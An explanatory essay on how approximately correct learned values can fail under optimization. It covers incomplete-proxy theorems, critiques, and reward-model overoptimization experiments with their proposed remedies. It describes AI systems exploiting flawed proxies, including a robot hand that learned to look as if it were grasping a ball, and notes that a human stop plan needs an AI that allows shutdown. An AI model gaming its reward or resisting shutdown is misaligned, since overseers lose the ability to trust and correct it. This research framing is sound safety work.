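Grace expects learned values to be close to human ones, and two commenters on her 2019 post argued about how to measure closeness. The more skeptical one thought that small changes in values might be harmless if "small" meant what people mean by it. But values are fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance, and nobody knows how to write down the human measure.

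The more optimistic commenter answered that machine learning seems very good at learning which things are similar. Simple handwritten rules for recognizing images or speech would be fragile too, but learned systems recognize both well. The skeptic replied that a system can predict images well and still differ from people in which things it treats as similar. The optimist thought richer data would mostly fix this, and that a system that could see, touch and hear things would learn roughly the human concept of a tree, though perhaps not of a Christmas tree. The skeptic accepted this for trees but not for values, and did not see how anyone could check whether the system's concepts matched people's.

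The optimist agreed with the skeptic that if developers froze an AI's learned values and then made it much more capable, things would be reasonably likely to go badly. The optimist was hopeful partly because an AI would presumably keep learning. The optimist also wanted AI systems that help people as a personal assistant does, without first working out everything people value. The skeptic thought this only moved the problem, since "helping" and "wanting" are also hard to define.

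For a maximizer with fixed values, the 2ε bound gives one good measure of how close two scores are, which is the largest difference between them across all the states the AI could bring about. Similar wording, similar network weights and a low average error don't guarantee that this difference is small. Unfortunately, nobody can calculate it for human values without knowing U.

The skeptic later sketched a different approach, based on how sharply utility falls as the world moves away from the best state. Near that state, one can write

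U(*w*) ≈ U(*w\**) − ½ × (λ₁*d*₁² + λ₂*d*₂² + …),

where each *d* is how far the world has moved in one direction and each λ is how sharply utility curves in that direction. If λ is 0.01, moving one unit costs 0.005. If λ is 100, moving the same distance costs 50. An AI that can change the world only in directions people hardly care about will do little harm, while one that can move it in the other directions may do a lot.

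This explains how the same distance can be both harmless and ruinous, but its inventor said the sketch had a very long list of problems. One is that it describes only states near the best one. A world in which an AI has hacked all the sensors is far from the best state, so the formula doesn't cover that danger.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* is a short research proposal from the group Dovetail to study how often approximate values lead to disaster. It gives the extreme example of putting a minus sign in front of a utility function, which barely changes the function's description but would lead an AI that maximized the result to bring about the worst possible world. By the measure that matters for a maximizer, however, the change is huge, because it reverses the score of every state.

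The proposal also describes a case in which small changes have small effects. If values are shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, where lower is better, a slight change in the shape moves the lowest point only slightly. For example, if people like a room best at 20 degrees and their discomfort is the square of the difference from 20, an AI that aims for 20.1 degrees causes a discomfort of only 0.01.

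Dovetail's researchers believe that a substantial fraction of the approximations of human values that might realistically end up in an AI would lead to catastrophe under a plausible amount of optimization, and that another substantial fraction would lead to a good outcome. They think much of the remaining work is purely mathematical. But they don't estimate either fraction, and mathematics alone could not provide an estimate, because the fractions also depend on which approximations training tends to produce.

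## What happens to attributes the objective leaves out

One kind of approximately correct objective ranks worlds sensibly by everything it includes but gives no weight to something people care about, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. Russell warned informally that an optimizer will often push the variables its objective leaves out to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized this warning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proving that under certain conditions, a robot that optimizes any incomplete proxy for long enough will make people arbitrarily worse off. How far this result applies to learned values depends on those conditions.

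### The model

A human relies on a robot to improve the world. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, such as health, free time or clean air. More of any attribute is always better, so the true utility U is strictly increasing in each one. U is also continuous, so it never jumps when the world changes slightly.

The model represents the robot's limited resources with a constraint function C, which is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. A state *s* is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, so when the robot has used up its resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute *i* also has a minimum value, *b*ᵢ.

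The human can't list everything that matters, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and omits the rest. The proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the world gradually, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume complete optimization, meaning that the proxy eventually gets arbitrarily close to the highest score possible in any state. They assume nothing about the path the robot takes or how long it needs.

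### Two theorems

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into some final state *s\**, every omitted attribute *k* ends up at its floor:

*s\**ₖ = *b*ₖ.

To prove this, suppose the robot stopped while an omitted attribute was still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy. This would increase the proxy's score, so the robot had not finished optimizing.

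This need not be bad, because the floor might be a comfortable place. Theorem 2 describes when the loss has no limit. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low, and consider all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least *u*:

{*s* : C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u*}.

The theorem states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

- This set is compact for every *u*.
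- For every *u*, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a level B such that if the floor *b*ₖ is below B, complete optimization brings true utility down to *u* or lower.

A set of this kind is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In practice, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The set's definition does not include the floors, which appear only in the second condition.

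Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least *u* has the highest proxy score among them. If the floor is low enough, the same swap as before, lowering attribute *k* a little to raise a counted one, produces a state with a higher proxy score than that maximum. A robot that optimizes completely must eventually exceed the maximum and stay above it, and from then on the world is worth less than *u*.

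If the set is not compact, some attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the world remains worth at least *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that improves as the attribute changes in this way, so the robot can optimize the proxy completely and keep returning to states worth at least *u*. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical critique of the model, gives a simple example. Let U = *x* + 2*y*, let the constraint be *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and let the proxy count only *y*. Each unit of *x* the robot gives up allows another unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so the robot can keep reducing *x* forever and people only gain.

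Compactness is hard to picture, so Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition based on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the sensitivity of an attribute:

(∂U/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ).

The sensitivity of attribute *i* is roughly how much utility people gain per unit of resources spent on it. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually falls toward zero, if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if each unit increase in any attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources. The first condition is a version of diminishing returns. Trading health for income might be worthwhile at first, but each further trade helps less, and eventually the trades do harm.

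### A recommender that neglects its users

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and interface space. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

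Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which uses the whole budget. It then raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

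Most of the optimization is good for people. True utility rises to its maximum of 20 and stays at or above its starting level until the proxy passes 14. The system then gains the last 1 percent of its score by giving up all the remaining diversity and well-being, which lowers utility by nearly two points.

The harm from omission also depends on how many attributes the designers leave out. If they added diversity to the proxy, the system would end with three attributes at about 5.8 and well-being at zero. True utility would be 17.3, higher than at the start but below 20.

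Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it does not quite fit their model. They require the constraint function to increase with every attribute, and a square increases only above zero. Lowering well-being from 0 to −1 would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the system has no reason to go below zero even if nothing prevents it. The example therefore shows a fall from 20 to 14.1, but not an unlimited one.

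### A loss without limit

A different constraint does produce an unlimited loss. Let there be two attributes, with

U = *x* + *y* and e^*x* + e^*y* ≤ 2,

and let the proxy count only *x*. One can think of two goods that share two units of resources, where *x* and *y* are the logarithms of the amounts. Doubling the supply of either good then adds the same value whether the supply is large or small. The best state gives each good one unit, so that *x*, *y* and U are all zero.

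Starting from this best state, the robot takes resources from *y*. When *y* has fallen to −5, *x* is about 0.69 and U is about −4.3. When *y* has fallen to −10, *x* is only 0.003 higher, while U is about −9.3. The proxy can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693, but the robot can always get a little closer to that limit by lowering *y* further, so U keeps falling forever if *y* has no floor.

This constraint increases with both attributes, as the model requires. The set in Theorem 2 is also compact. Neither attribute can exceed 0.693, so a state worth at least *u* cannot have either attribute below *u* − 0.693. The example fails the last part of Proposition 1, because raising *y* barely increases the constraint when *y* is very low. But that proposition is only a sufficient condition, so Theorem 2 still applies.

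### A small weight instead of none

The two goods allow a direct test of Grace's distinction between leaving a value out and giving it the wrong weight. Let the proxy be *x* + *wy*, where the correct weight *w* is 1. The robot then gives *y* a share *w*/(1 + *w*) of the resources, and the true utility is

U = ln(4*w* / (1 + *w*)²).

The last column below rescales this so that the best state is worth 1 and a state with none of either good is worth 0.

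| Weight on *y* | Share of resources for *y* | True utility | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | −0.12 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 9% | −1.11 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 1% | −3.24 | 0.20 |
| 0 | approaches 0% | falls without limit | approaches 0 |

Halving an attribute's weight does little damage. Even a hundredfold error causes a fixed loss, whereas the loss from omitting the attribute keeps growing. Each further tenfold cut in a small weight adds about 2.3 points of loss, so underweighting resembles omission only when the weight is extremely small. This supports Grace. The robot optimizes completely in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the proxy.

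Underweighting looks better still if the robot can increase the total supply. Suppose it expands the resources from 2 units to 1,000. With a weight of 0.01, it gives *y* about 10 units, ten times what *y* had at the start. The allocation is badly lopsided, but people have more of everything. With a weight of zero, *y* gains nothing from the expansion.

But the test favors Grace because, under the proxy, the value of an extra unit of *y* rises without limit as *y* runs out. Suppose the robot instead values an amount *b* of the second good at *w* × ln(1 + *b*) rather than *w* × ln *b*. It now treats the last of *y* as something people could do without. For any weight of 0.5 or less, it allocates nothing to *y*, and true utility again falls without limit. A proxy can therefore include an attribute and still lead a robot to eliminate it. The earlier AI that added up novelty and comfort made the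 same mistake.

Grace's argument also needs the small weight to be positive. If training examples rarely depend on some attribute, training does little to set the network's weight for it, and that weight could end up negative. A robot with a slightly negative weight on *y* would work to reduce *y* even when it had no better use for the resources. Grace could answer that people write so much about what they value that the examples should at least determine the sign, though this is harder to defend for consciousness than for boredom.

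### Stopping short of the maximum

Complete optimization matters as much as complete omission, because the loss becomes infinite only in the limit. In the example with two goods and a proxy that counts only *x*, a robot that stops halfway to the highest possible proxy score leaves U at about −0.19. At 90 percent, U is −1.39, and at 99 percent it is −3.6. The theorem doesn't estimate how quickly a real AI would approach the limit.

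Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* without assuming that the objective leaves out particular attributes. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In their model, an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two cases.

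Marklund and colleagues prove that under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But they also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives results that are valuable as well as safe. The recommender likewise reaches its best state partway through the optimization.

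### Floors

Theorem 2 guarantees ruin only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. If *y* could fall no lower than −1 in the example with two goods, completely optimizing *x* would leave utility at −0.51. Neth argues that this makes compactness too weak to explain why optimizing proxies goes wrong. He uses a similar example with U = *x* + *y*, the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, floors of zero and a proxy that counts only *x*. Completely optimizing this proxy always ends at a utility of about 4.25, so people who start at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, end up worse off, while people who start at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, gain slightly.

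Neth separates two kinds of loss. One compares the final state with the best possible state, as regret does, and the other compares it with the present. Starting from (2, 2), the regret is about 2.4, yet people end up 0.25 better off than before. Someone who asks whether the result is tolerable may care more about the second comparison.

His other complaint is that compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever utility has a lower limit. The example with two goods shows that this failure can matter little to people. Converting U to a scale from 0 to 1 leaves the order of all the states unchanged, and the robot that ignores *y* behaves the same way. But utility can no longer fall below zero, so the set in Theorem 2 is no longer compact. An "arbitrarily large" loss may therefore just reflect how someone chose to number the outcomes. This doesn't settle what a lower limit would mean for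 futures worse than extinction.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor, so complete optimization cannot lead to a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's, so complete optimization leaves people worse off than they are now. Both conditions depend only on how states rank, so they can hold whether or not utility has a lower limit.

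Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness because it starts from the present world. For example, if every possible world without conscious beings is worse than ours, then an AI that gave consciousness no weight and eliminated it would make the world worse. However, optimization can do harm even when Actual Balance fails. The recommender starts at a utility of 16, and some states with no well-being are worth 17.3, so neither omitted attribute meets the condition on its own. The system still ends at 14.1 because it eliminates both attributes.

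### Shared resources

The swap in the proofs works only if lowering an omitted attribute frees something the robot can use. NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, published its four referees' reports. One referee wrote that the assumptions about strictly increasing functions were "doing a lot of work", and that a casual reader might think the results were deeper than they were. The referee's rough paraphrase of Theorem 1 was that if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can.

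In practice, increasing one attribute often makes it easier to increase another. A farming AI that counts only the harvest has good reason to protect the soil, even if soil isn't part of its objective. If workers produce most on eight hours of sleep but would like nine, an AI that counts only production will let them have eight rather than drive sleep to its minimum. In the model's terms, the constraint function would not increase with sleep over the whole range, because more sleep, up to eight hours, would make more production possible.

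Some readers therefore doubt that the paper shows much about real systems. Many things people value are hard to produce separately with current technology, so an AI that increases one will tend to increase others too. But this protection could weaken as AI improves. For example, a farm needs healthy workers only until machines can do the work more cheaply. An AI with very advanced technology might find ways to produce each thing it is scored on without any of the things that used to come with it.

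Another referee objected in 2020 that the model assumes an AI with general abilities, while real systems did specific, limited tasks. This objection is much weaker now that developers build general-purpose systems. The same referee also doubted that a list of numbers can represent human preferences and that people can always combine such a list into a single score. That doubt applies to nearly every formal argument about U, including those with optimistic conclusions.

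### When the AI knows that something is missing

In the model, the robot treats omitted attributes as worthless. An AI might instead know that its list is incomplete. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* considers such an AI, which can raise 1,005 variables. People definitely care about five of them and also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the AI doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 units. Returns diminish, so spending 200 units on a variable raises it to only about 14, roughly the square root of 200.

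An AI that maximizes the five known variables gives each of them 200 units and ignores the rest. The average value across the 105 variables that matter is then about 0.67. If the AI instead weights each unknown variable by its one-in-ten chance of mattering, it gives the known variables about 67 units each and the unknown ones about two thirds of a unit each. The expected average rises to about 1.17 because the first units given to a variable add more value than later ones, so spreading some units across the thousand unknown variables is expected to gain more than the five known ones lose.

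The post then makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning 40 times harder to raise. An AI that maximizes the expected average barely raises these, although some of them probably matter. This would be dangerous if people need a little of everything they care about. The post's solution is to change the AI's goal from the average to the lowest value among the variables that matter. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one of them matters is about 99 percent, so the AI raises them all.

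With this approach, the objective underweights attributes it would otherwise leave out. An AI that gives an attribute a 10 percent chance of mattering has a reason to preserve some of it, and diminishing returns make that reason stronger as the attribute becomes scarce. The AI can still be a maximizer, which is encouraging for anyone who expects future systems to optimize hard.

The post acknowledges that somebody would still have to generate the list of a thousand candidate variables, and that people might want less of some real attributes, not more. Commenters added that real-world variables affect each other, and that the AI's own actions might change how a variable relates to human welfare. One suspected that the real world has too many variables for the calculation to be feasible. The AI's probabilities also have to be reasonable. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 reply, points out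 that reasoning with probabilities does not guarantee that they are well calibrated, meaning that things given a 10 percent chance turn out to be true about 10 percent of the time. With square-root returns, an AI that underestimates the chance that a variable matters by a factor of ten will give it about a hundredth of the resources it should.

### When the proxy counts everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls tradeoff proxies, which include every attribute and are wrong only in how they trade one against another. The paper comes from Dovetail, the group that proposed measuring how often approximate values lead to disaster. Like U, a tradeoff proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.

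Including every attribute in the objective does provide some protection. As optimization increases, the AI moves toward the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another, so it has no reason to waste anything people value. But some states on the frontier can be bad. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states form a bounded set, some tradeoff proxy will drive true utility to η or below if and only if the frontier contains a state with true utility of η or less. Since no possible state improves on a frontier state in one attribute without being worse in another, a proxy can reward every attribute and still have its maximum at any chosen frontier state.

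One example is an AI that buys ingredients for a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Buying better ingredients means serving fewer meals. One tradeoff proxy scores highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and customers get no satisfaction, even though more satisfaction always raises the score for a given number of meals.

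Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that such a proxy exists, not that training would find it. In the example with two goods and floors of −5, the worst frontier states have a utility of about −4.3. A proxy of the form *x* + *wy* selects the one where *y* is at its floor only if *w* is below about 0.0034, roughly a 300-fold error. Proxies of other forms could select that state with errors that look milder. Reaching the worst state of all requires an unusual set of possibilities, in which some frontier state, compared with any other possible state, is worse on at least one attribute. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural".

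They get a bleaker result when developers know only that the proxy rarely differs much from U on randomly sampled states. However strict the limits on how often and how much it may differ, some proxy that meets them will lead to the worst possible state in the limit. Its score can have a thin spike over that state, too narrow for sampling to find. Making sure a score rises with everything people value therefore rules out some disasters that testing for average agreement does not.

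### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two kinds of remedy. For this part of the paper, they add assumptions about the shape of U and C that make returns diminish smoothly. The first remedy is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. Its proxy is then true utility with those attributes held at their present values. By Proposition 2, the proxy equals U in every state the robot can reach under this restriction, so any change that raises the proxy also raises U.

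The guarantee can be of little use. In the recommender, holding diversity and well-being at 7 each leaves only enough resources to keep revenue and engagement at 1 each, so the system can't improve anything and utility stays at 16. Reaching the maximum of 20 would require lowering diversity and well-being, which the system isn't allowed to do.

One of the NeurIPS referees pointed out that keeping things constant can also be harmful. A robot that keeps omitted attributes constant would have to keep cutting back a growing tree if the tree's height were one of them. A robot that only avoided causing changes would leave the tree alone, but it would need to distinguish its own effects from other changes, even for attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard.

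### Changing the proxy in time

Their other remedy is to let the human switch the robot off or give it a new proxy at regular intervals. Proposition 3 shows that this alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, so the only safe course is to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing. They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as much as needed to free resources for the attributes its proxy counts.

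Under Theorem 3, the human should give an efficient robot a proxy made up of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, where people gain most per unit of resources, provided that these sensitivities are strictly higher than all the others. Any increase in the proxy then raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. In the proof, the robot moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The gain is proportional to the size of the change, while the approximation errors grow with its square, so for small enough changes the gain exceeds the errors.

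The recommender's designers chose a proxy that is right at first. Revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being start at about 0.07. People should therefore want resources moved to the first pair until all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal. The designers' mistake is to keep using the proxy after that.

Proposition 4 adds a limit on how fast the robot can change the world. If the robot changes the world at a rate below ε and the human updates the proxy every δ units of time, the world moves less than ε × δ between updates. As long as that distance is small enough to keep the world within the region where Theorem 3 applies, every step is an improvement. The human can therefore handle a faster robot only by updating more often. The proposition doesn't establish whether people could do this in practice.

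The process can stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the recommender starts with three attributes at 1 and the fourth at about 9.85, which gives a utility of 12.85. The first three are equally sensitive, but the proxy can include only two of them. The system might then take resources from the third attribute instead of the fourth, even though resources do much less good in the fourth, so Theorem 3 gives no guarantee in this case.

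The procedure in Proposition 5 avoids the stall by combining both remedies. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. In the same example, the first step trades the 9.85 against one of the 1s until both are 7, which raises utility to 16. The next two steps each trade a 7 against a 1 until both are 5, which raises utility to 18 and then 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible outcome, but it requires both the efficient robot and the ability to hold attributes fixed.

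It also needs a lot of information. The NeurIPS referee who gave the example of the growing tree also noted that nobody can calculate sensitivities without knowing U, and that anyone who knew U could give it to the robot. Neth makes the same objection and adds that the human must be able to measure every attribute at some point, although people use proxies largely because they can't. One could reply that the human needs only the ranking of the sensitivities in the current state, which people may know fairly well. A parent can tell that a child needs sleep more than another toy without a theory of the child's whole welfare. But people can only make this kind of judgment about attributes they have thought of.

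Neth considers a less demanding plan, in which the AI optimizes the best available proxy and the human stops it when things start getting worse. The human then only needs to know whether U is rising or falling. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* develops a version of this for trained agents, with a stopping rule that provably avoids pushing the proxy past the point where the true objective begins to fall. Knowing when to stop would be harder in a whole society, because the damage might take years to appear, or people might blame a natural disaster for a decline the AI had caused. The plan also requires an AI that will let the human switch it off.

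## What has been measured in trained models

The theorems about heavy tails and omitted attributes describe what could happen when an AI optimizes a flawed proxy. Researchers have also optimized real models against flawed proxies and measured the results. In many of these experiments, the proxy score keeps rising while performance on the true goal improves, levels off, and then gets worse, a final stage called overoptimization.

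To detect it, researchers need to know how good a very large number of answers really are, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore let a large reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for the human judges. Their experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model scores pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counts as the preferred one.
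2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these comparisons.
3. The researchers optimize a language model's answers for the proxy's score alone.
4. They plot the proxy score and the gold score as the optimization gets stronger.

The gold model, trained on human judgments, had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing.

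### Best-of-*n* sampling

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model leaves the language model unchanged. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

To see why, let *u* be the share of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. A single random answer is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The best of *n* answers has a density of *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1), which is highest when *u* is near 1. The KL divergence is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the second density divided by the first. This equals ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*, and the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*.

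For *n* = 1,000 the formula gives about 5.9, and for *n* = 60,000 about 10. Once *n* is large, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3. The derivation assumes no two answers tie, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes the formula as an upper bound on the divergence.

### The curves

Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and looked for a formula that would predict the gold score. For best-of-*n* they settled on

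gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*),

where the unoptimized model's average score is zero. The number α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization pulls it down. They chose this formula from experiments with *n* up to 1,000, then tested it with *n* up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well.

The table shows the curve for made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

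| Answers compared | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers. Comparing more than that is wasteful, but it becomes harmful only beyond 200 billion answers, where the formula predicts the same gold score as for a single random answer. For any α and β, the KL divergence at that point is four times its value at the peak.

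Reinforcement learning is a stronger method, because it changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Here the best formula was

gold score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*),

with different values of α and β. The gold score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* did for the same gain in proxy score, so this result does not mean that reinforcement learning is safer. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A model can change a lot without affecting its score, or change slightly in a way that exploits an error,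 so even these simple experiments had no single measure of optimization strength.

The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization gets stronger, the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on.

### Reward-model size and data

Larger reward models held up better under optimization. In the best-of-*n* experiments, α and β both changed smoothly with the number of parameters, and β fell as the proxy grew. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, one value of α fitted every proxy, so only β, the downward pull, depended on size. This trend gives some support to Grace's side, because the errors that matter most under optimization shrank as the learner improved.

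Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy faster than one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, but training a proxy on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

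Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. They proved that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality can be at most

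σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The minimum reflects two limits. A language model that stays close to its starting point cannot gain much even with perfect information, and one that moves further away cannot gain from distinctions it hasn't learned from the data. The second limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With σ and *p* both equal to 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million at most 5.4.

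To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy rose roughly in proportion to the square root of ln *M*. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but plain ln *M* explained 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to the comparisons to reverse a third of the labels.

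The result qualifies Grace's hope that more data will bring learned values close enough. More data kept helping, but each further improvement required many times as much. The theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so it leaves out most of what a learner could infer about unfamiliar answers from familiar ones.

One step in Aouad and colleagues' proof is more encouraging. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected true quality given the data. The expected true quality of the answer the AI picks then equals its expected proxy score, so stronger optimization never makes things worse on average, though the gains level off when the data run out. The declines in real experiments therefore come from proxies that are overconfident about unfamiliar answers, not from limited data alone. But nobody knows how to compute the ideal proxy for human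 values.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the decline also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. Smaller models and models held closer to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length.

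### Ensembles and constraints

A developer can train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests two versions of this idea. One uses the lowest score from any of the models, and the other uses the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-*n* sampling, neither version showed any overoptimization over the range tested, whereas a plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

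Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The cautious ensembles reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a KL penalty used with a single reward model worked like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

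Training a full ensemble of several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a design that needs less, in which one network produces several scores. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had in 2022. The single-network design reduced the fall and achieved gold scores similar to those of a full ensemble.

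Ensembles help only where their members make different mistakes. If the same misleading kind of output fooled everyone who labeled the data, every reward model would learn to reward it, and they would all make the same mistake.

Another remedy is to collect fresh human judgments during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that dividing the distance *d* into *k* stages and retraining after each one would raise the final gold score by β*d* ln *k* and multiply the highest achievable gold score by *k*. This assumes that each new reward model is as reliable for the changed language model as the first one was for the original. They expected the calculation to fail beyond some number of stages and did not test it.

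### How often the true reward falls

Language-model experiments cover only a few proxies at a time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues tested many more by generating thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and built a series of ten proxies that resembled it less and less. They optimized each proxy with increasing strength, and in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases, the true reward fell below an earlier peak.

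The experiment shows that a decline is common but not inevitable, and that it becomes less likely as the proxy gets closer to the true reward. That percentage is not an estimate of how often a carefully learned proxy would fail, because the experiment included proxies that had little to do with the true reward, which makes failure more likely, and the count includes even tiny drops. The worlds were also very small, with at most a few hundred states.

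The paper explains the decline with geometry. Each possible way of behaving can be pictured as a point in a walled field. Someone wants to go as far north as possible, but a flawed instruction scores them on distance north plus distance east, so they head northeast. They gain ground in both directions until they reach a wall, and following it takes them two steps east for every step south. Each time, their score rises by one, but they end up a step further south.

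Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it stops the optimization once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

In the field, the angle between north and northeast is 45 degrees and the length of the proxy's vector is √2, so the threshold is 1. Walking northeast raises the score by 1.41 per unit of distance, but following the wall raises it by only 0.45, so the rule stops the walker at the wall.

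In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true goal in the field had been east instead of north, the angle would also have been 45 degrees, and following the wall would have been right. The rule has to stop anyway because the proxy and the angle are the same in both cases. Someone who wants only a tolerable outcome might gladly accept that loss. But the guarantee depends on θ, and a developer who underestimates the error in the proxy could lose as much as one who never stops.

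### What a gold model cannot reveal

A gold model is a flawed proxy for human judgment. Experiments that use one can measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one, but not how far the large one departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They give the example of a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same judgments would have rewarded that behavior. They also note that the small and large models may make similar mistakes, in which case the curves would understate the problem.

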